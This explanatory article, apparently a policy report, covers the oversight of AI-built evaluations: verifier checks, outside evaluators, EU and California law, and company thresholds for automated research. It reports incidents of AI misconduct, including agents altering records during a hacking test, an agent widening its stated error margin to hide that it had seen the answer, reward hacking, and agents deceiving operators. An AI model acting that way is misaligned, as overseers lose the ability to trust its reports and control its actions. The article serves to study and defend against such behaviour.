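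Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are unavoidable in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths. Bringing in an outside firm doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, and the press releases didn't mention the possible conflict.

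More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. The most useful suggestion is to use several groups, because that would make it harder for a company to quietly shut out a critical one. The groups could still share errors if they all use the same models to read the material for them, as the Hugging Face investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol.

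Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest and plenty of time would have to rely on immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to generalize results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are less accurate for groups of agents than for single models. Eric Syphard of Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI for clients, told Curi that many evaluations ignore how much a model's responses vary and how often it writes insecure code. Mallen still sees fairly strong evidence that current models aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task when they game it.

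### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's claim

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows in unusual detail what an outsider can establish. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

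METR got the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. It used these to confirm that the published summaries broadly matched the private material. It also found a mistake in Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. Fifteen had put the chance below 50%, but the other had never directly answered the question. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the count, and it recommends that people read the first.

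The questionnaire was also slanted. Its introduction described it to staff as a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and its key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do. It recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

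METR also saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five employees about their answers, though it had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard. It lacked the expertise to check Anthropic's assumption that automation of AI research would come before dangerous automation in biology or cybersecurity. It doubted that ruling out full automation was enough, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if agents did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

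METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use won't be available for a model that a company doesn't release.

The review also came late. METR began work on March 6 and published on May 8, three months after the model's release. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview for ten weeks, and neither the report nor the review covered that model. Anthropic again had a veto over publication, though it didn't ask for any redactions. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a veto.

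According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's next risk report, in August, still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because the company's best task-based tests no longer distinguish stronger models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not.

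### Checking a test suite that an AI wrote

A company can check an AI-built evaluation more carefully without waiting for better institutions. Suppose version B has written 200 refund tasks and a verifier, and the retailer's engineer has a week to decide whether to use them to choose the next version. The procedure below combines checks that researchers have used separately. Zhu and colleagues used fresh answers, held-out models and fake answers in EvalBuilder, but none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

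The engineer first freezes the test by copying the tasks, verifier, harness settings and decision rule to a place where no agent can edit them. She also records which version of each model she used. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an evaluation should disclose, including the tools, resources and methods used to draw out a model's abilities. The frozen copy lets her detect later changes, including well-meant repairs that somebody makes only because a favoured version scored badly, but not faults that were there from the start.

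Next she has every version answer all the tasks again, ideally three times. Fresh responses expose a test that B tuned to answers it had already collected, as happened in EvalBuilder. Repeated runs also show how much scores vary by chance. But they won't catch a verifier that always accepts "refund issued" when no refund was made.

She then adds held-out models, which at the retailer could be five retired versions that B has never seen and whose complaint rates she knows. If the test ranks them in the same order as the complaints did, that is decent evidence for the test, because a random ranking would match only one time in 120. Three versions would be too few, since a random ranking would match one time in six. This step catches a test that works only on the versions B used to build it, but it can't reveal a weakness in a skill that all five retired versions handled equally well.

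The engineer can test the verifier directly by planting answers that she knows are wrong, such as a confirmation without a payment, a refund of $101 where the limit is $100, or a string of polite keywords. She also includes some correct answers with unusual wording. This catches verifiers that ignore the answer, count keywords or reject good work. If the verifier rejects all of 30 varied wrong answers, she can be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than one in ten wrong answers of those kinds. The test doesn't cover kinds of error that she didn't think of, so a colleague who hasn't seen the verifier should write some of the wrong answers.

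Chan and colleagues propose a similar exercise for whole companies. An AI system would be told to sabotage research or manipulate evaluation results in a copy of the company's working environment, and the company would measure how many attempts its oversight caught. At the retailer, the engineer could slip a faulty task into the suite and see whether the person who approves it notices.

People then grade a random sample of real answers without seeing the verifier's scores. The sample has to include answers that passed, or the check will find only the errors that lowered scores. If 5% of the verifier's grades are wrong, 45 answers give a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake, and 90 answers give 99%. If only 1% are wrong, it takes about 230 answers to reach 90%. Sampling catches misgrading that nobody thought to plant, but misses rare errors and errors that the human graders would make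 too.

Finally, the engineer records who approved the test, which frozen version they approved, what evidence they saw and who decided to act on the result. An overseer can then tell whether a person made the decision and whether anyone had checked the version of the test it relied on. The record alone won't reveal a fault in the test, but it may make the other steps work better. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to automation. But whoever signs the record can also be made a scapegoat for a system she couldn't control, so she should be able to explain, without help from an AI, what the verifier accepts and why.

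A test can pass all these checks and still leave out something important. Suppose none of the 200 tasks involves gift cards, and the five retired versions all handed gift card requests to a human, so the omission doesn't affect their ranking. Version C is the first to handle gift cards itself, and it gets them wrong. The frozen test hasn't changed, fresh answers give the same scores, the retired versions come out in the right order, the verifier rejects the planted faults, and the sampled grades are correct. The engineer can explain every task in the suite, so she signs. Her best chance of noticing the gap is to ask the people who answer customers' complaints to list, before any of them sees B's tasks, what customers ask about.

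## What current law and company commitments require

The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York would let the retailer's engineer skip every check described above. She could have version B write the refund tasks, grade the answers and switch the company to version C automatically. These laws require testing mostly from developers of the most capable models, and they do not specify how much of that testing an AI system may do.

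The table asks the same four questions of each rule. "Silent" means that the text neither permits nor forbids the practice.

| Rule | Must somebody evaluate the model? | May an AI write or grade the test? | Must the company disclose that? | Who must make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | Silent | Not specifically, but regulators can demand the methods | Silent |
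| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, usually with outside evaluators too | Silent | Not specifically, but the methods go to the regulator | The company; silent on whether a person must |
| California SB 53 | Yes, as the company's own framework describes | Silent | Silent | The company; silent on whether a person must |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | SB 813 is silent | State-approved verifiers must describe their methods | SB 813 is silent |
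| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Silent | Silent | Much as in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | The audit duty doesn't settle this | The audit duty doesn't settle this | The audit duty doesn't settle this |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring tools | Yes, against thresholds set in advance | Silent | Not specifically | A person must be able to overrule the system |
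| GDPR Article 22 | No | Not addressed | The person affected must learn that the decision is automated | A person, with exceptions |
| California's 2026 law on dismissals | Not part of the ban | Not part of the ban | Not part of the ban | Not an AI system alone |
| Company safety policies | Yes, by the company's own promise | OpenAI's policy provides for automated tests | No specific promise | Company leaders |
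| White House Accord (voluntary) | Companies pledge to monitor their systems | Not among the main pledges | Not among the main pledges | The company |

Laws on AI models mostly require an evaluation but don't require a person to decide how to act on the results, while laws on decisions about people are much stricter about who makes them.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and places extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also attack the model in tests to find its weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

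The article doesn't specify who or what should write the tests, so a developer could let an agent write the tasks and verifier, as in EvalBuilder, provided the result met the standard. No clause specifically requires developers to disclose the use of a model judge, but the technical documentation must cover the criteria, metrics, methods and results, so a complete description would presumably mention one. On request, the developer gives the documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, but doesn't have to publish it.

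The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter sets a higher standard for evaluations, which need internal validity (a faulty method didn't produce the result), external validity (the result applies to behavior outside the test) and reproducibility. GPT-5.4's keyword-counting verifier would fail the first requirement no matter who had written it. Regulating a test's quality rather than its author is sensible, since people also write many faulty tests. But it works only if someone competent checks the quality, and the developer does the first check itself.

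Signatories also promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. If they found nobody, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The promise binds only companies that signed the safety chapter. NPR reports that the AI Act itself recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it.

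The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so signatories must consider it when they look for dangers such as loss of control. The Code sets no level of automation at which they must stop. Each company defines its own risk levels and promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Managers could keep that promise and still accept an AI system's recommendation without reading the evidence.

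Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission suspected that an agent had weakened a verifier, it could, in principle, have experts rerun the tests.

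The Act is weaker before a model goes on the market. It exempts research, testing and development at that stage, which is when agents do much of their choosing between versions. A developer that later releases a model must still assess systemic risks that came from its development. But these duties may not apply at all to a model that never leaves the company, such as the main research model in the July incident.

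### State laws that reach inside the company

California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the approach as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

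The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses third parties and reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), the company must review the framework at least once a year. A company could comply by writing in its framework that agents will draft and grade the tests, and then having them do so.

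Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish the results of its risk assessments and disclose the involvement of any third-party evaluators. A system card can serve this purpose, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to disclose the involvement of AI evaluators, so Anthropic's paragraph about Opus 4.6 debugging its own tests exceeded the requirement. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule if it claimed that experts had graded a dangerous-capability test when a model had.

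SB 53 also requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. An agent that quietly loosened a verifier while choosing the next version could count as such a risk. Developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, though Morrison Foerster points out that a developer may specify another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn from these summaries about a handover before the model's release.

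State law reserves the word "catastrophic" for single events that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains. A company may therefore think that a change to one verifier is far from causing such an event, and leave it out of the summary.

The rules for reporting incidents have a similar gap. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if it does so outside a test meant to provoke that behavior and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July agents altered records during a hacking test, not a deception test, so lawyers could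 argue about whether this qualified. Governor Gavin Newsom later asked experts whether the definition should explicitly cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. However, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without checking whether its tests measure the right thing. Annual audits are also infrequent compared with the loops described earlier, in which agents can produce 80 versions in one search.

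No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the bill has support from both parties and that Ted Lieu, a Democratic co-chair of the House AI caucus, has called for a committee vote.

Courts can also hold companies responsible after something goes wrong. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case could make companies more careful about what their agents do to outsiders, but a faulty internal test may not harm anyone a court would recognise as a victim.

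### Rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws governing AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as two tiers. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 lets the state designate some with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations." SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire these organizations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

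A company still has a reason to get an audit, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. A cheap, reassuring audit could therefore have some value in court, which makes the standards for auditors more important.

SB 813 doesn't mention tests that AI systems write or grade. An organization seeking designation as an auditor must tell the state which benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it plans to use, and later submit yearly summaries of its methods. An auditor that relied on an AI model to grade tests would presumably have to describe it. An auditor that redacts part of a yearly report must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The law defines an auditor as a person or organization, so an AI system can't hold the designation, but the definition doesn't stop an auditor from giving most of the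 work to an AI system.

AB 1405 has the stricter independence rules. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

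These rules concern conflicts of interest among people and firms, and are hard to apply to software. For example, an auditor might use OpenAI's newest model to grade a test of that same model. The rules would bar a former OpenAI employee who had built the test six months earlier from taking part in the audit, but it is unclear whether they would bar the model. They prohibit any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity, and a regulator would have to decide whether making the same errors as the tested model counts as such an interest.

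An executive order of September 18 requires the state to publish the application requirements and criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that key work on the auditor registry must be finished by December 1, 2027.

### What California's experts recommended

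The order also asked experts whether frontier developers, which build the most capable models, should have to host designated verifiers at their labs. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 16 and recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the summary in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set the baseline standards.

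UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously with sufficient access and give regulators unredacted findings. Neither the headline recommendations in the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' longer list includes a requirement that these verifiers work on site. Access matters more than location, because someone working remotely who can read every change to an automated verifier could catch more than someone at the lab who sees only finished reports.

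Adopting this plan would answer part of the second question in the table. A developer's own agents could still write tests for its engineers, but the tests used for compliance would come from a licensed outside verifier. The verifier could use AI agents too, so the law would need a rule on how the verifier checks their work. To make verifiers less dependent on developers, the report suggests that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself.

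The experts also want the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as a model designing its successor "without human input". Read literally, that definition would exclude a case where agents wrote all the code, ran every test and selected the winning version, while one researcher chose the general direction. CalMatters describes the proposal more broadly, as allowing limits on the use of AI to design AI. A bill would have to specify which definition applies.

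Other recommendations would give regulators more information by having developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The computing figure would show the scale of automation but not what the agents control. An agent can write a release threshold with almost no computing, while an agent running millions of routine tests under a rule set by a human could use a great deal.

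None of this is law yet. The legislature was due to return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He didn't make the same promise about mandatory verifiers in his statement to CalMatters.

### Where the law does require a person

Other laws already limit AI systems' decisions about people. If the retailer uses an AI tool to screen job applicants, the EU AI Act classes this as a high-risk use. Under Article 14, the tool's maker has to design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule it and stop it. The employer has to assign the job of overseeing the tool to people with the necessary skill, training and authority.

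These duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, explicit consent and specific legal authorisation. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

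In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implies. The same reasoning would fit AI evaluations well, since a manager who always releases the highest-scoring version is in effect basing the decision on the evaluation alone.

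California added a narrower protection in September 2026, when it banned employers from dismissing workers on the decision of an AI system alone.

All three rules apply only when a decision affects a person with legal rights, such as a rejected applicant, a borrower or a dismissed worker. When an agent keeps version C and discards version B, neither version has such rights, and the agent isn't processing anyone's application or employment record. The July coordinator's assignments also fall outside the rules because the agents it managed weren't employees. If it had assigned shifts to human staff based on their behavior, the AI Act's employment rules could have applied.

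Choosing a version of the screening tool can still affect more people than any single hiring decision. Suppose an agent picks between two versions, and the one it picks wrongly rejects an extra 3% of 10,000 applicants, or 300 people. The law would require human oversight of the screening but not of the agent's choice, which was not a decision about any particular applicant.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act indirectly regulates the selection. Before such a system goes on the market, its maker must test it against "prior defined" metrics and probability thresholds suited to its purpose. At least for hiring tools, this makes GitLab's advice to settle the decision rule in advance a legal duty. The Act doesn't require a person to write the thresholds, and the retailer's refund agent normally wouldn't be high-risk.

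### Company thresholds for automated research

Developers' own safety policies deal with automated AI research more directly than these laws do.

| Company | Threshold in its policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI speeds up progress enough to compress two years into one |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model has the effect of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
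| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost |

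The Google DeepMind wording comes from its September 2025 framework, and the OpenAI wording dates from April 2025. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

Most of these thresholds measure how fast research moves or how much labor AI replaces, and neither is a good measure of who controls the evaluations. Suppose researchers spend 20% of their time on evaluation and agents take over all of it, including writing every test. Even if the agents' work took no time, Amdahl's law implies that research would become at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast, far below the twofold and fivefold speedups in the table. A company could therefore reach step five on the scale of handing over control without crossing a speed threshold.

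Companies also commit to different responses when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires strong security controls at the High level. At the Critical level, it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it might not pause if it had no significant lead over competitors.

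OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about testing methods. It relies on automated evaluations that staff can run often, backed by slower and more thorough investigations. "Automated" can mean an ordinary script or a model judge, so the term doesn't establish that the framework allows an AI system to write the test. An internal safety group advises, company leaders decide and a board committee oversees them. This makes people responsible for the final decision, but it doesn't ensure that they understand the evidence.

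In September 2026, OpenAI also issued a statement on safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework already applies a similar review to large internal deployments of models that reach its automated-research thresholds. A safety case for training would move review closer to the stage at which agents compare and discard versions. But its evidence would still come largely from evaluations, and if agents had built those evaluations badly, the safety case could reach the wrong conclusion.

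### The Accord and the first embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions. NPR reports that they also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could keep the pledge by hiring one auditor to review its written procedures, without letting anyone check whether its tests of AI systems work.

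OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a stronger promise on September 12, when he matched Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later, OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a verifier that accepts wrong answers, especially if the company has already published a score that the verifier inflated.

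OpenAI named its first assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months |
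| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's six-person team alone would have about 500 working days in total if everyone worked full-time. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 working days at OpenAI. Apollo will look at training, testing and internal use, the stages the AI Act covers least well. It also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers will have some idea of what it couldn't check.

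Assessors have less access than employees do. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may approach. If other employees contact Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the story, which NPR reported, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

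Some limits on assessors are easy to defend, since a leak of model weights or security details could do real harm. Limits on which employees they can talk to are a bigger problem when they investigate AI-built tests. An engineer who knows that an agent rewrote a verifier just before a deadline may not be on the approved list, and the assessors wouldn't know to ask for her.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has the final say over too much of the assessment's scope for it to be truly independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more positive about the choice of assessors and the value of their work, but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and doesn't mention the pledge. The pilot can fulfill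 the Accord and still fall short of the pledge, because the Accord asks for much less.

Transluce has the task closest to checking an AI-built evaluation, because it will examine OpenAI's tests as well as its models. It would need the history of changes to the evaluation code to find out which tests an agent wrote or repaired. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by ITPro, lists source code among the materials that assessors may receive when their evaluation needs it. But Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. If OpenAI hasn't approved access to the change history, Transluce could find a faulty verifier without knowing whether a person or an agent introduced the fault.

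## The arguments over restricting the capability

A government could restrict AI systems' ability to build evaluations, a developer's use of that ability on its own models, or the developer's reliance on the results.

The ability is hard to define in law because ordinary programming depends on it. An agent that writes checkout software for the retailer also writes small programs that submit a test order and confirm that the total is right. A verifier for refunds works the same way, so a law against models that can write verifiers would cover every good coding model. Setting a maximum score on a benchmark of test-building instead would have two problems. The builders in EvalBuilder, which measures this skill directly, did only slightly better than chance, and a developer could keep its model under the limit by testing it with a poor harness.

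Use is easier to define than capability, because a law can refer to the model, the test it edited and the date. Some cases would still be unclear, such as when last month's version of a model repairs the tests for this month's version. Reliance is easy to identify when a company decides on a release, because it makes that decision at a definite moment. It is harder to identify when a search program discards 79 of 80 versions overnight.

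### A repair two days before release

A hypothetical case, prompted by Anthropic's disclosure that Opus 4.6 debugged its own evaluation software, can help compare possible rules. A company wants to release a model on Friday. Its policy allows this only if the model solves fewer than 20% of 50 hacking tasks, and on Wednesday the model has solved 12, or 24%. Staff ask the model to look for bugs in the verifier, the software that checks whether each attack worked. The model reports that the verifier accepted three attacks that didn't work, and it makes the verifier stricter. The score falls to 9 tasks, or 18%, so the company can release the model.

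The repair may be correct, but nobody has checked whether the verifier wrongly rejected any working attacks, and a single such error would bring the score back to 20%.

| Option | Effect on the repair | How somebody could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No specific rule | It stands | There is nothing to check |
| Disclosure | It stands, but the company reports the change | Compare the report with the history of changes |
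| Bar on a model altering its own release tests | A person or another model has to make it | Inspect editing permissions and logs |
| Independent re-testing | It stands only if an outside tester agrees | Read the tester's report and confirm that the company released the version tested |
| Cap on automated research, or a licence for it | A waiting period leaves it alone, but a licence could forbid it | Inspect logs of which model did which research job |
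| Pause or ban | There is no new model to release | Track chips and inspect data centres |

### No specific rule, or a duty to disclose

Without a specific rule, the company's main legal reason to be careful is that it could be sued if criminals misuse the model. Having no such rule adds no cost and lets the company fix real bugs quickly. But it does little about a bad repair that causes no visible harm until several later models have passed the same test.

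President Trump is the most powerful supporter of light regulation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for milder rules. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model without a law forcing it to, though it can do this only if its tests reveal the problem.

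A duty to disclose would require the company to report that the model had edited the verifier and that the score had fallen from 24% to 18%. An outsider could then ask to see the three answers. Reporting this would take little effort, because software teams already keep a history of changes, but the duty would need to be specific. Once models write most of a company's code, AI systems will have helped with nearly every test, so disclosing only that they helped would give a regulator no useful information. A useful rule would require companies to report the score before and after each change to a release test.

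Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting on automated research, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with figures such as how much AI is used in high-stakes decisions and how many times AI systems tried to subvert research. Confidentiality would ease companies' worries about trade secrets, but an industry total would hide a single repair like this one.

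### Keeping a model away from its own release tests

A rule against models altering their own release tests would keep the new model from doing Wednesday's job, but the company could still give the job to an engineer, an older model or another company's model. The rule would remove the new model's best opportunity to distort the result deliberately and prevent ordinary reward hacking from affecting the verifier. It wouldn't prevent a one-sided search for bugs, because an engineer who wants to release on Friday also has a reason to examine only the accepted answers.

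The main drawback of a restriction is that the newest model may be the only one able to find a subtle fault in time. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting the model report faults in the test but not edit it, which is roughly how BenchGuard divides the work between models and people. This leaves an obvious loophole, because an engineer could paste the model's code into the verifier and the log would show a human edit.

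California's new law already forbids human auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not include a similar rule for models in the five principles for AI legislation he set out on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Those principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier" (Amodei, 2026).

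Anthropic is introducing a voluntary rule that comes close to such a restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Repairing its own release tests isn't that kind of research, so the new model could do it during the 14 days without Anthropic breaking the rule.

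### Independent re-testing

Mandatory re-testing would bring in an outside tester before Friday, but a new set of 50 tasks would reveal little. If the model's true success rate is 18%, its score on 50 tasks will fall between about 7% and 29% in most runs, so it could be above or below the limit even if the repair was sound. Narrowing the margin of error to three percentage points would take about 630 tasks. The tester would learn more by regrading all 50 original answers by hand, including the 38 that the verifier had rejected from the start, but would need the company's records as well as its model to do so.

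According to InfoCom, Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a law that allows training or deployment to be blocked under certain conditions. Companies would also have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally. They would remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the new rules, so passing the outside test wouldn't protect a company that had hidden an incident.

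Secure AI Now's advocacy article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* is also mainly concerned with internal use. It calls on Congress to require the kind of assessment METR carried out by agreement. It argues that nearly every AI bill in Congress deals with testing before public release, although companies use their best models internally for months before that. The article cites METR's count of 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived their operators or both. In one, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer and then widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

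Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, also wants common rules. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying on better security alone a "losing battle", because agents will be more capable in six months and may still try to influence the scorer.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan fails if the regulator fails, and that regulating the richest companies lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports his view. The objection about newcomers is weaker if the rules exempt small companies. According to the aggregator BestHub, Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory testing covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion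 in AI research spending. Amodei still has an interest in rules that Anthropic already follows, especially because the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November. Licensing several testers would reduce reliance on one regulator's judgement, but the government would still choose whom to license.

Blocking unsafe models had some federal support before Amodei's proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would give the government this power and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further.

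### A limit on speed or on capability

Amodei's speed limit is a stricter version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, and to give researchers time to study the new model.

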